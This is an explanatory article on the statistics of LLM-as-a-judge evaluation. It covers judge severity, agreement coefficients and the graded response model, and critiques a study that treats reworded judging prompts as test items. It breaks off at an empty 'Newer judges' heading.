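# Separating judge noise and prompt effects from quality in LLM-based evaluation

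## What a judge's score is made of

"LLM-as-a-judge" means using a large language model to evaluate text or images, most often the output of other language models. Researchers and companies use it to grade summaries, conversations, answers to open questions and generated pictures because it costs far less than paying people to read everything. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call it the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of documented commercial deployments. The scores depend partly on the quality of the output, and partly on which model judged it and the wording of that model's instructions. Statistical models from educational testing, built for human examiners, can estimate and remove some of these judge and wording effects. What remains is usually called "latent quality", and how closely it matches the quality people care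 about is an open question.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives an example. A researcher asks a language model where statisticians chose to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War, and grades the answer on a rubric from 1 (completely off topic) to 10 (deep understanding). "The areas with the least bullet holes" earns about 3. An answer that gives the reason, that aircraft hit in those places rarely came back, earns 9 or 10. Grading by hand is slow, so the researcher gives the rubric and a few graded examples to a second language model, the judge. The answer is the sample, the rubric and instructions form the judging prompt, and each call to the judge is a run. The judge could also compare two samples and choose the better one instead of giving a score.

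### The parts of a score

The simplest account of a score is a sum:

score = overall mean + latent quality − judge severity + prompt effect + judge-by-sample disagreement + run noise

- The overall mean is the average of all scores in the study, and every other term is a departure from it.
- Latent quality, written θ, is how far a sample stands above or below the average sample after removal of the other influences.
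- Severity is how far below the average judge a given judge scores, whatever the sample.
- The prompt effect is the amount by which one wording of the judging prompt raises or lowers all scores.
- Judge-by-sample disagreement is the extra credit or penalty that one judge gives one sample, beyond what severity and quality predict.
- Run noise is the variation that remains when the same judge scores the same sample again with the same prompt.

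Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a fuller version in which a prompt's effect can also vary by sample and by judge. Severity and the prompt effect move all scores up or down together, while sample-specific disagreements and noise change the order of the samples. A uniform shift doesn't affect a ranking, but it matters when scores are compared with a pass mark. Kishore also warns that a reworded prompt counts as a variant only if it keeps the same rubric, because adding a criterion changes what is being judged.

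The size of the noise term varies widely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and attributed 44.7% of the variance in scores to differences between runs. By contrast, a pilot in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) scored 20 responses twice and got identical scores both times.

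Nothing in the sum refers to human judgment, so if all the scores come from language models, θ is in effect what the judges agree on, and an error common to all of them counts as quality. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) recount in *The History of Educational Measurement* how the economist Francis Edgeworth faced the same problem in 1888. He split examination marks into a true value and errors due to the examiner, the task and the combination of the two. He took the true value of a piece of Latin prose to be the central mark among equally competent judges, but saw that it could not be checked the way a shopkeeper can check kitchen scales against a finer balance: "in intellectual ponderation we have no atomic balance". Human ratings are the closest thing to such a check for language-model judges, but they have errors of their own.

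### Who scores what

Suppose judges A and B score the same five summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. Judge A gives 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Judge B scores each summary one point lower, giving 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and here it is 1. But if a summary needs a 3 to pass, judge A passes four and judge B passes two. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found this pattern in real judges, which were up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point essay scale even though their correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56.

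Severity can also reverse a ranking if different judges grade different systems. Suppose system X's summaries deserve 4.0 on average and system Y's deserve 3.5. If a strict judge that scores half a point too low grades X, and a lenient judge that scores half a point too high grades Y, then X will average 3.5 and Y will average 4.0.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
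| System X | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| System Y | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

If the strict judge grades only X and the lenient judge only Y, X gets 3.5 and Y gets 4.0, so Y scores higher even though X is better. The observed difference is the true difference of 0.5 minus a severity difference of 1.0. If both judges grade everything, each judge's severity shifts both means equally and cancels out of the difference. The means still depend on the panel, since a third, stricter judge would lower both, but X would stay ahead by half a point.

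In a crossed design, every judge scores every sample. Language models make such designs easier to run. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays three times each, far more than a human panel could manage. In an uncrossed design, each judge scores only some of the samples. If the strict and lenient judges share even a modest number of samples, a statistical model can estimate the gap between them and adjust their other scores for it. If they share none and each judge scores only one system, no statistical model can tell a strict judge from a weak system without outside information.

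Crossing does not remove every judge effect. Dubois and colleagues list a known bias in which judges give higher scores to output from the same model. If the lenient judge is also system X, this bias raises X's mean but not Y's, so averaging does not remove it. Nor can a single run for each judge and sample separate a judge's consistent tendency to score that sample low from random variation. The amount of modelling needed therefore depends on the study design. Plain averages may be enough to rank systems in a crossed study, but an incompletely crossed one needs an explicit estimate of judge severity before its averages mean much.

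### Measuring agreement

Because correlation ignores severity, many studies report how often two raters give the same verdict. Raw agreement has its own weakness, which is that raters who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each assigned labels at random with their usual frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Judges A and B above never give the same score, and their chance agreement is 0.20, so their kappa is −0.25 even though their scores have a correlation of 1.

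Correcting for chance can change the agreement figure a lot. Norman and colleagues found that judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert human preferences, had raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85% agreement on all pairs would give a kappa of about 0.78.

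Kappa can also be low because one label dominates, even when the judges agree on most answers. Suppose two safety judges each flag five answers out of 100 as unsafe, and two of those answers are the same. The judges agree on 94 answers, but they would agree on about 90 by chance because both almost always choose "safe", so kappa is only 0.37. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a milder real case, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures.

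Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and can handle missing scores. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The analyst chooses how to weight disagreements, so a 4 against a 5 can count less than a 1 against a 5. With squared distances, judges A and B have an alpha of about 0.65. The same ten scores yield 1, 0.65 or −0.25, depending on how much a constant one-point gap counts as disagreement. *Rating Roulette* (2025) applies alpha to repeated runs of one judge to measure how consistent its scores are.

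### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between samples. Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Validity still requires some reliability, because a thermometer whose readings vary randomly is no use either.

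A judge's scores can be consistent without being valid. The pilot judge whose scores never changed had a reliability coefficient of 1.000, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out that the coefficient would have been the same if the scores had been worthless. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but favoured answers in one position by more than ten percentage points over an even split, a bias that rerunning them would not have removed.

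A reliability figure also depends on what the analyst counts as error. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of a single judge and prompt agreed with an alpha of .91 to .94. When variation across judges and prompt wordings also counted as error, the reliability of a single score was .74. The higher figures measure only how consistently the same judge scores with the same prompt.

### From points to probabilities

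The additive sum can predict scores that are off the scale. If judge B scores one point below judge A, the sum predicts a 0 from B when A gives a 1, the lowest possible score. Most statistical models of judges avoid this by adding up effects on an unbounded scale, such as log-odds, and converting the total to a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds z back to a probability. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of .50, .73, .88 and .95. A one-unit step changes the probability a lot near .50 and little near 0 or 1, and no step can push it past either limit.

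Scores from 1 to 5 are ordered categories, and the distance from 1 to 2 may not equal the distance from 4 to 5. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat each score as a coarse reading of a position on a continuous scale, with a cutpoint between each pair of neighbouring scores. The log-odds of scoring 4 or more are the position minus the cutpoint between 3 and 4. If the position is 2 and that cutpoint is 1, the probability of scoring 4 or more is .73. A judge one unit more severe lowers it to .50. For a much better sample, at position 4, the same severity lowers it only from .95 to .88. The cutpoints come from the data and can be unevenly spaced. Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible to treat scores as plain numbers instead, if the scale has at least five fairly even categories.

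Many of these models are Bayesian. They start from a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before seeing the data, and combine it with the data to get a posterior, the updated distribution. Suppose samples average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a single score has the same standard deviation. A sample that scores 5 then has a posterior mean of 4, because half of its lead over the average is probably luck. Four scores averaging 5 would raise the estimate to 4.6 if their errors were independent. Four runs of one judge would not meet this condition, because the judge's severity affects all of them. The psychologist Truman Kelley published the same rule for adjusting exam marks toward the average in 1923. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, but it can be misleading if the model is wrong.

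Item response theory, the source of many of these models, grew out of a problem with exams because a raw mark mixes the student's ability with the difficulty of the questions. According to the history by Clauser and colleagues, L. L. Thurstone placed questions and test-takers on one scale in 1925, and Ledyard Tucker gave a mathematical form in 1946 to the curve that links ability to the chance of a right answer. Paul Lazarsfeld contributed the idea of an unobserved trait behind the answers. Frederic Lord combined these ideas in a 1952 monograph, and Allan Birnbaum recast the curves in logistic form later that decade. In 1960 Georg Rasch, working separately in Denmark, published an equivalent of the simplest version, in which the log-odds of a right answer are the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Fumiko Samejima extended the theory to ordered marks in 1969. *Diagnosing the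 Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies Samejima's model to judges, treating the sample as the student and each wording of the judging prompt as an exam question.

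## The graded response model, with judging prompts as test items

An exam with each question marked from 1 to 5 produces a table with a row for each student and a column for each question. A judge that scores many samples under several wordings of its prompt produces a similar table, with a row for each sample and a column for each wording. Choi and colleagues (ICML 2026) analyse this table as if it came from an exam, with latent quality θ in place of ability. A strict wording lowers every sample's score much as a hard question lowers every student's mark, so a model that separates ability from difficulty can also separate quality from wording.

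Most uses of item response theory in AI research assign the roles differently. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines work in which the test-takers are language models and the items (test questions) come from a benchmark, so the table has few test-takers and many items. Choi and colleagues have many samples but only four items: the original prompt and three copies of it, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The R package *Item Response Theory Modeling and Scoring for Judgment Data* is a precedent for putting judgments in this form. It treats each member of a panel of judges as an item, following a method that Myszkowski and Storme published in 2019.

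### From an impression to a score

Choi and colleagues take their model from Samejima's *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (1969). Their derivation starts with a continuous quantity Z, which they describe as an internal impression of the sample:

Z = θ + noise

The noise follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its standard deviation is about 1.81/α, so a prompt with discrimination α = 2 has half as much noise as one with α = 1. Z is an unobserved variable used to get from θ to a score, and the method does not look for it inside the language model.

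Thresholds cut the line of possible impressions into bands. A scale from 1 to 5 needs four of them, β₂, β₃, β₄ and β₅, in rising order. An impression below β₂ produces a 1, an impression between β₂ and β₃ produces a 2, and so on up to a 5 for anything above β₅. A sample therefore scores at least k when Z reaches β_k, which happens when the noise is at least β_k − θ. With logistic noise, the probability of this is:

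P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

When θ equals β_k, the probability is .50, so a threshold is the quality at which a sample has an even chance of scoring k or higher. Discrimination, α, sets how fast the probability changes on either side of the threshold. For a sample one unit above the threshold, the probability is .62 if α is 0.5, .73 if α is 1, and .88 if α is 2.

The probability of one particular score is the difference between neighbouring values:

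P(score = k) = P(score ≥ k) − P(score ≥ k + 1)

Every sample scores at least 1 and none scores 6, so the first of these cumulative probabilities is 1 and the last is 0. The thresholds must increase because otherwise some of the differences would be negative.

With only two categories, such as "understandable" and "not understandable", there is one threshold, and the formula becomes the two-parameter logistic model, with parameters α and β. Choi and colleagues use this model for yes-or-no criteria. If α is also the same for every item, the model is equivalent to Rasch's. The cutpoint model of Dubois and colleagues, as described earlier, is the graded formula with α fixed at 1. Choi and colleagues let α vary because one wording may produce sharper distinctions than another. They reject the partial credit model, a relative of Rasch's model for ordered scores, because it gives all items the same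 discrimination.

### The effect of a stricter wording

For example, an average sample has θ = 0. If a prompt has α = 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the sample's log-odds of scoring at least 2 are 2 × (0 + 1.5) = 3, a probability of .95. Its probabilities of scoring at least 3, 4 and 5 are .73, .27 and .05. Its mean score is 1 plus the sum of these four probabilities, or 3.0.

If a reworded prompt raises every threshold by 0.5, to −1, 0, 1 and 2, the four probabilities fall to .88, .50, .12 and .02, and the mean falls to 2.52.

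| Prompt | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .05 | .22 | .46 | .22 | .05 | 3.00 |
| Stricter | .12 | .38 | .38 | .10 | .02 | 2.52 |

The sample is the same in both rows, so the whole drop of 0.48 comes from the prompt. For an excellent sample, with θ = 3, the same change of prompt lowers the mean only from 4.94 to 4.86.

Changing the discrimination has a different effect. If α falls from 2 to 0.5 and the thresholds stay at their original values, the average sample's mean score remains 3.0, but the mean for a sample at θ = 1 drops from 3.95 to 3.46. The less discriminating prompt roughly halves the gap between the two samples without being stricter overall.

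### Working back from scores to quality

In practice the analyst has the scores and wants to estimate θ. Samejima's method assumes local independence, which means that once θ is known, the score on one item gives no further information about the score on another. The probability of a whole set of scores, given θ, is then the product of the probabilities of the individual scores.

Suppose a sample gets a 3 from the original prompt above and a 2 from the stricter one. At θ = 0, the probability of that pair is .46 × .38, or about .18. It is about .02 at θ = 1 and about .08 at θ = −1, so θ = 0 fits best of the three. The 2 lowers the estimate only slightly because it is a common score for an average sample under the stricter prompt.

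The model also gives more weight to prompts with higher discrimination. Suppose two yes-or-no prompts both have a threshold of 0, but the first has α = 2 and the second has α = 0.5. If one sample passes only the first prompt and another passes only the second, a plain average gives them the same score. Under the model, with a standard normal prior for θ, the most probable values are about 0.37 for the first sample and −0.37 for the second.

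Samejima treated the discriminations and thresholds as known. Choi and colleagues estimate them from the same table as θ. They can do this because every variant scores every sample, so a strict variant produces a column of low scores. With this crossed design, ranking the samples by mean score will give nearly the same order as θ if all four variants have similar parameters. The model's main advantages over the mean are that it estimates the uncertainty for each sample and allows for uneven gaps between scores.

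### Fixing the scale

The scores alone cannot determine the units of θ. In the example above, α was 2 and the thresholds were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Double every θ and every threshold, halve α, and all the probabilities stay the same. Adding 10 to every θ and every threshold changes nothing either, because the formula uses only the difference between them. In general, for any positive a and any c, the model gives identical predictions after these replacements:

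θ → aθ + c, β → aβ + c, α → α/a

Choi and colleagues set the scale of θ with a prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The average sample is then at about 0, and one unit is about one standard deviation of quality among the samples. A sample with θ = 1 is better than roughly 84% of them, at least according to the judge.

This makes θ relative to the set of samples. A summary with θ = 1 among poor summaries may be worse than one with θ = 0 among excellent ones, and an analyst could not tell this from either fitted model. To put the two sets on one scale, the analyst needs samples that appear in both, or some other link between them.

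The prior also removes a judge's overall severity from θ. Judges A and B in the earlier example scored five summaries one point apart. If they did the same under every prompt variant, and the analyst fitted each judge separately, the two fits would give each summary the same θ, and the one-point gap would appear in the thresholds. This is convenient for ranking, but the analyst can't tell from θ alone which judge passed the right summaries.

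In the monograph, Samejima called the origin and unit of the latent scale arbitrary, even for exams. An analyst can therefore say that student A is better than B and B is better than C, but not that the first gap is larger than the second. Samejima suggested that linking the scale to "some important external variable" might solve this problem, because the analyst could then choose units that make the relationship linear. For judges, the obvious external variable is a set of human ratings.

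### Judges that use different parts of the scale

Fixing the scale matters most when Choi and colleagues compare one judge with another. Given a scale from 1 to 5, one judge may use all five scores and another only 3, 4 and 5. The first judge's data yield four thresholds, but the second's yield only two, because without any scores of 1 or 2 there is no way to estimate where those bands end. A prior could supply values for the missing thresholds, but the data would do little to constrain them. Choi and colleagues conclude that the two judges' α and β values are not comparable.

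They compare the judges on θ instead. Every sample has a θ regardless of which scores the judge uses, and the prior gives each judge's θ values the same nominal mean and spread. This lets them compare the two sets of values directly and check whether both judges place the same samples near the top.

It doesn't fully remove the effect of scale use, though. Three categories usually carry less information than five, so the prior pulls the estimates harder toward 0. If a judge gave every sample a 4, its scores couldn't separate the samples, and every estimate would stay near 0. A narrow spread of estimates can therefore come from coarse scoring as well as from a judge that rates the samples as similar. Estimates can also share a mean and standard deviation without measuring the same thing, as people's heights and incomes do after standardising.

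### Whether θ is the sample's own quality

Choi and colleagues introduce θ as "latent genuine quality", and in their ICML slides they call it "a property of the sample, not the instrument". In the paper's conclusion, however, they write that θ "captures perceived sample quality". These claims differ because a summary has only one genuine quality on a given criterion, but each judge can perceive that quality differently.

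The study's results support the second description. Choi and colleagues estimated θ separately for seven judges and for human raters. If θ were a property of the sample alone, the eight sets of estimates would differ only by estimation error. But on the image tasks the judges' scores were nearly uncorrelated with human ratings, and in their plain-language summary for ICML they write that some judges "appear to assess something humans do not".

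The reason lies in the noise term. The model assumes that the noise is independent from one prompt variant to the next, so that errors tend to cancel as scores accumulate. Suppose a judge misses a factual mistake in a summary and gives it a 5. A typo or an extra line break in the instructions is unlikely to change that, so the other three variants probably produce a 5 as well. A more realistic equation for a single judge is:

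Z = actual quality + judge's error on this sample + noise

Only the noise changes between variants. The scores depend on the first two terms only through their sum, so the model estimates the sum and labels it θ. The error can be a systematic bias as well as an isolated mistake. If a judge rewards length as well as accuracy under every wording, θ blends the two. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly capture a preference for longer answers, for answers in a certain position, or for the judge's own output.

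A calculation shows how little extra variants help. Suppose that actual quality has a variance of 1, the judge's error a variance of 0.5 and the noise in each variant a variance of 0.8, all independent. For simplicity, suppose also that the analyst sees the impressions directly and averages them.

| Number of variants | Share of variance from θ as estimated (quality plus judge's error) | Share from actual quality |
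|---|---|---|
| 1 | .65 | .43 |
| 4 | .88 | .59 |
| 40 | .99 | .66 |

With 40 variants, the average measures the judge's view almost perfectly, but a third of its variance still comes from the judge's error. Adding more variants could not raise the last column above .67.

Choi and colleagues defend their interpretation of θ by comparing the number of scores with the number of unknowns. With 100 summaries, four prompt variants and a scale from 1 to 5, the model estimates 120 unknowns (100 values of θ, 4 discriminations and 16 thresholds) from 400 scores. They argue that θ is over-determined as soon as there are two variants, and so reflects the sample "instead of the quirks of one measurement instrument". But the count would be the same if the other three variants merely duplicated the first one's scores. Having more scores than unknowns can establish that the model has a well-defined best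 fit, but not what θ measures, because θ would also capture any error shared by all four variants.

### How alike the variants are

The strength of this objection depends on how closely a judge's errors match from one variant to the next. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured something close to this: how strongly a judge's errors correlate when it votes repeatedly on which of two answers is better. They used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. For models in the Qwen3 family, the correlations were between 0.944 and 0.972, and going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The correlations were lower for the MiniMax models, at 0.664 to 0.706.

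If the errors of n ratings have a correlation of ρ, the ratings are worth roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four ratings are worth about 1.04 if ρ is 0.95 and about 1.3 if it is 0.68. The votes in this experiment came from repeated runs of one prompt, so reworded prompts might differ a little more, though Choi and colleagues made only small edits. Across variants on the text tasks, they report values of .81 to .99 for McDonald's ω, a coefficient that approaches 1 when several sets of scores rise and fall together. We would expect such high agreement from an accurate judge, but also from one that repeats its mistakes.

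Treating repeated scores as independent makes the estimates look too certain. Under the original prompt in the worked example, a score of 3 is about 2.1 times as likely from a sample at θ = 0 as from one at θ = 1. Four independent scores of 3 would favour θ = 0 by a factor of about 19. If the last three repeat the first, the correct factor is still about 2.1.

Test designers call this problem local dependence and usually try to remove it. *Confirmation of unidimensionality of the Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI)* names highly similar content as one of its causes and flags pairs of questions whose residuals, the parts of the answers the model doesn't explain, correlate above 0.20. In *The Relationships, Employment, Autonomy, and Life Satisfaction (REALS) Measures for Autistic Adults*, the questionnaire's developers dropped one question from nearly every such pair. *Dimensionality and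 predictive validity of the HAM-Nat*, on a medical school entrance test, notes that dependence inflates reliability coefficients. Choi and colleagues have a good reason to create near-duplicates, which is to test whether trivial edits change the scores, but this design is poorly suited to showing that θ is free of the judge's own errors.

The usual check on residuals may miss the problem. It works when two questions in a long test share something that the other questions lack. If all four variants share an error, the model includes it in its estimate of θ, and the residuals can look independent. Human ratings are more likely to reveal the error. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment (2026)*, for example, fits a rater model and then compares which samples remain hard to score for people and for judges.

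Near-duplicate prompts can also distort the weights. Suppose three variants are almost identical and a fourth is worded differently, in a way that makes the judge detect factual mistakes. The first three produce similar scores, so the model will tend to give them high discrimination. The fourth's scores often differ from theirs, so the model will tend to give it lower discrimination and less weight, even if its scores are the most accurate. The prior for α, which has 95% of its probability between about 0.4 and 2.7, limits this effect but doesn't reverse it.

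### A separate layer for the judge's reading

Educational researchers met a similar problem when several examiners marked the same answer. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, criticised models that treat all the marks as independent once the student's ability is known. In such a model, adding examiners appears to increase the precision of the ability estimate without limit, even though the student has answered no more questions. The paper's model adds a layer between ability and marks. Ability influences an unobserved "ideal rating" for each answer, the mark that an unbiased and perfectly consistent examiner would give, and this rating influences the actual marks. Extra examiners improve the estimate of the ideal rating, but the number of answers limits how much they can improve the estimate of ability.

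For language-model judges, the equivalent layer would be each judge's reading of a sample, which would sit between the sample's quality and the scores under different wordings. More wordings would make the estimate of that reading more precise, but learning more about quality would require more judges. The extra layer also requires more computation. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, note that separate latent variables for each response can make a model demanding or even infeasible to fit, and propose a more flexible alternative.

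Varying the judge is also likely to matter more than varying the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models with different prompts and found that the choice of model was the largest source of variance, both for rating sentiment and toxicity and for marking answers right or wrong. Some of that variance comes from how lenient each judge is overall, which thresholds can absorb. Some comes from disagreement about particular samples, which no added layer can separate from quality when there is only one judge, because the two always appear together in the scores. Separating them requires ratings from other judges or from people, and any error that the other judges repeat will remain in θ.

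## Measuring how much the wording of the prompt matters

Many evaluations have only one judge, and any edit to its instructions could change the scores. To test this, Choi and colleagues made their three altered copies of each judging prompt as follows:

- In the typo copy, they scrambled letters in the five words with the highest attention weights in a small language model, Qwen3-8B. (Attention weights are a rough guide to which words most affect a model's output.) "Task" became "tsak".
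- In the newline copy, they inserted up to three extra line breaks.
- In the synonym copy, GPT-4o-mini replaced five verbs or adjectives, for example "evaluate" with "assess" and "aware" with "cognizant".

Choi and colleagues gave the same four prompts to seven judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. All ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their output. The judges scored news summaries from SummEval on four criteria, chat replies from TopicalChat on five, and answers to user queries from HelpSteer-2 on five. They also scored generated and edited images on six criteria, using a method called VIEScore. For each judge and criterion, the researchers fitted the graded response model to the scores from all four prompts and calculated two measures from the fit.

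### Prompt consistency and marginal reliability

Prompt consistency, written C_V, compares how tightly the scores sort the samples under each variant. For each variant p, the analyst groups the samples by score and finds the variance of θ within each group:

V_p = (sum of the within-group variances) / (m_p − 1)

Here m_p is the number of different scores that the judge gave under variant p. A small V_p means that samples with the same score have similar estimates of θ. C_V is the standard deviation of the four V_p values divided by their mean:

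C_V = SD(V_p) / mean(V_p)

If the four values are 0.28, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.32, C_V is about 0.05. Lower is better, and Choi and colleagues count anything up to 0.10 as a pass, a limit they borrow from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology.

Marginal reliability, ρ (not the error correlation of the previous section), compares the spread of the estimates with their uncertainty:

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean posterior variance)

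θ̂ is a sample's posterior mean, and the posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains about its θ. If the estimates have a variance of 0.80 and the mean posterior variance is 0.20, ρ is 0.80. The pass mark is 0.70, a convention from psychological testing.

Choi and colleagues take a ρ of 0.70 to mean that 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality. This overstates the share due to quality, because near-duplicate prompts make the posterior variance too small and because θ includes the judge's repeated errors.

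### Results for the seven judges

No judge passed on every criterion, and only about 11% of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion passed on both measures. GPT-4o did best, passing on 6 of 20 criteria. The judges were most stable on SummEval, where 9 of 28 combinations passed. No combination passed on the images.

All seven judges failed on TopicalChat's "understandability" criterion because ρ was between 0.34 and 0.53. Their answers were still consistent across variants, with a McDonald's ω of at least 0.90 for every judge. Understandability is scored yes or no, which gives little information about where a sample lies on a continuous scale.

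Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more consistent on text, but some of their comparisons show the opposite. Their clearest supporting example is SummEval fluency, where GPT-4o had a C_V of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini had 0.60. However, GPT-4o-mini was more consistent on coherence, and the larger Qwen3 model had a C_V of 0.74 on HelpSteer-2 verbosity, compared with 0.20 for the smaller one.

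| SummEval criterion | C_V, GPT-4o | C_V, GPT-4o-mini | ω, GPT-4o | ω, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Consistency | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

(A second table in the paper swaps some values between these two models on TopicalChat and VIEScore, so comparisons between them are safest on SummEval and HelpSteer-2.)

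For consistency and fluency, C_V is at least ten times higher for GPT-4o-mini than for the other judge, but ω is the same for both. Choi and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that ω misses some prompt effects. C_V may instead exaggerate them.

### Weaknesses of C_V

C_V is calculated from only four V_p values, and a single rarely used score can change any of them. Suppose a judge gives only 3s, 4s and 5s under three of the variants, and the variance of θ within each group is 0.2. V_p is then 0.6/2 = 0.30. Under the fourth variant, the judge gives one sample a 2. That group has one member and no variance, but it raises m_p from 3 to 4, so V_p falls to about 0.6/3 = 0.20. C_V is then about 0.16, which fails, even though only one score has changed.

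Choi and colleagues report bootstrap errors of at most 0.01 for C_V. A bootstrap repeats the calculation on resampled data to estimate how much the result would vary. But resampling with the same four variants can't show how much C_V would change with different typos or synonyms.

C_V can also miss large effects. If the typos lowered every score by exactly one point, from 2–5 to 1–4, each group would contain the same samples as before and C_V would be 0. ρ would also hardly change, because the thresholds would adjust to the shift. A judge could therefore pass both tests even if a few typos pushed many samples below a pass mark.

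### High reliability despite unstable prompts

On the images, C_V ran from 0.16 to 1.32, but ρ was never below 0.80. C_V and ρ can both be high because C_V depends on how much the four variants differ in precision, while ρ depends on how precisely they locate each sample together. VIEScore has 11 possible scores, so each group can be narrow and V_p small. For example, if V_p is 0.02 for three variants and 0.20 for the fourth, C_V is about 1.2. The three precise variants are still enough to locate each image, and the model will tend to give the fourth a low discrimination and little weight, so ρ can be above 0.90.

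Choi and colleagues instead take the result to mean that the judges order images reliably once the prompt is fixed. Their ρ comes from all four prompts combined, so it can't show this for any one of them. In the example, a researcher who used the fourth prompt would get a much less precise ordering. Even a precise ordering would not have been valid, because the judges' scores on these images were nearly uncorrelated with human ratings.

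With four variants, C_V cannot exceed about 1.73, which it reaches when one variant accounts for the whole total. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a C_V of 1.00 or more on all six image criteria, which suggests one outlying variant more than a general sensitivity to wording. The published tables do not separate the variants, so readers cannot tell which one it was.

### Rubrics, reasoning and rating scales

Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the TopicalChat prompts. More detailed definitions of the criteria often lowered C_V, and adding step-by-step reasoning sometimes lowered it further. For Llama 4 Maverick's ratings of naturalness, C_V fell from 0.49 to 0.19 with the detailed definitions, then to 0.06 with reasoning. But adding reasoning to the detailed prompt made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria, and its C_V for naturalness rose from 0.21 to 0.47. On the images, C_V stayed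 above 0.10 for every combination even with detailed prompts and reasoning.

The rating scale had more effect on ρ. Moving from three points to five raised ρ for naturalness from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, but moving to seven did not consistently raise it further. We would expect some increase from the statistical model alone, because a score on a longer scale narrows down θ more, so the higher values don't establish that the judges detected finer differences in quality.

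The printed prompts make these results harder to interpret. The SummEval template's instructions specify a scale from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), but its output format specifies 1 to 5. The original TopicalChat template has the opposite conflict, with 1 to 5 in the instructions and 1 to 3 in the output format. A small edit could make a judge switch from one range to the other, and two of the SummEval typos ("LONLY" and "SJON") are in the line that introduces the output format. If the experiments used the templates as printed, these contradictions may explain some of the apparent sensitivity to typos. The step-by-step template also specifies scores from 1 to 5 and instructs the judge to evaluate "the quality of the judgement", so it changed more than the amount of reasoning.

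*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of numerical range by allowing fractional scores on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Six LLM judges and 12 graduate students scored 150 samples from six benchmarks. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which, unlike ordinary correlation, counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. The ICC between the average judge and the average human was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to support a general rule, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench.

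A judge's scores on different scales are not always interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted the scores to a common range and measured how consistent each judge was across scales. The mean ICC was 0.958 on moral-choice questions but only 0.740 on MT-Bench. Pooling the benchmarks can hide low reliability on individual ones. On the 0–5 scale, the judge panel's reliability was 0.944 overall but 0.573 on SummEval, where the human panel's was 0.930.

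### Newer judges

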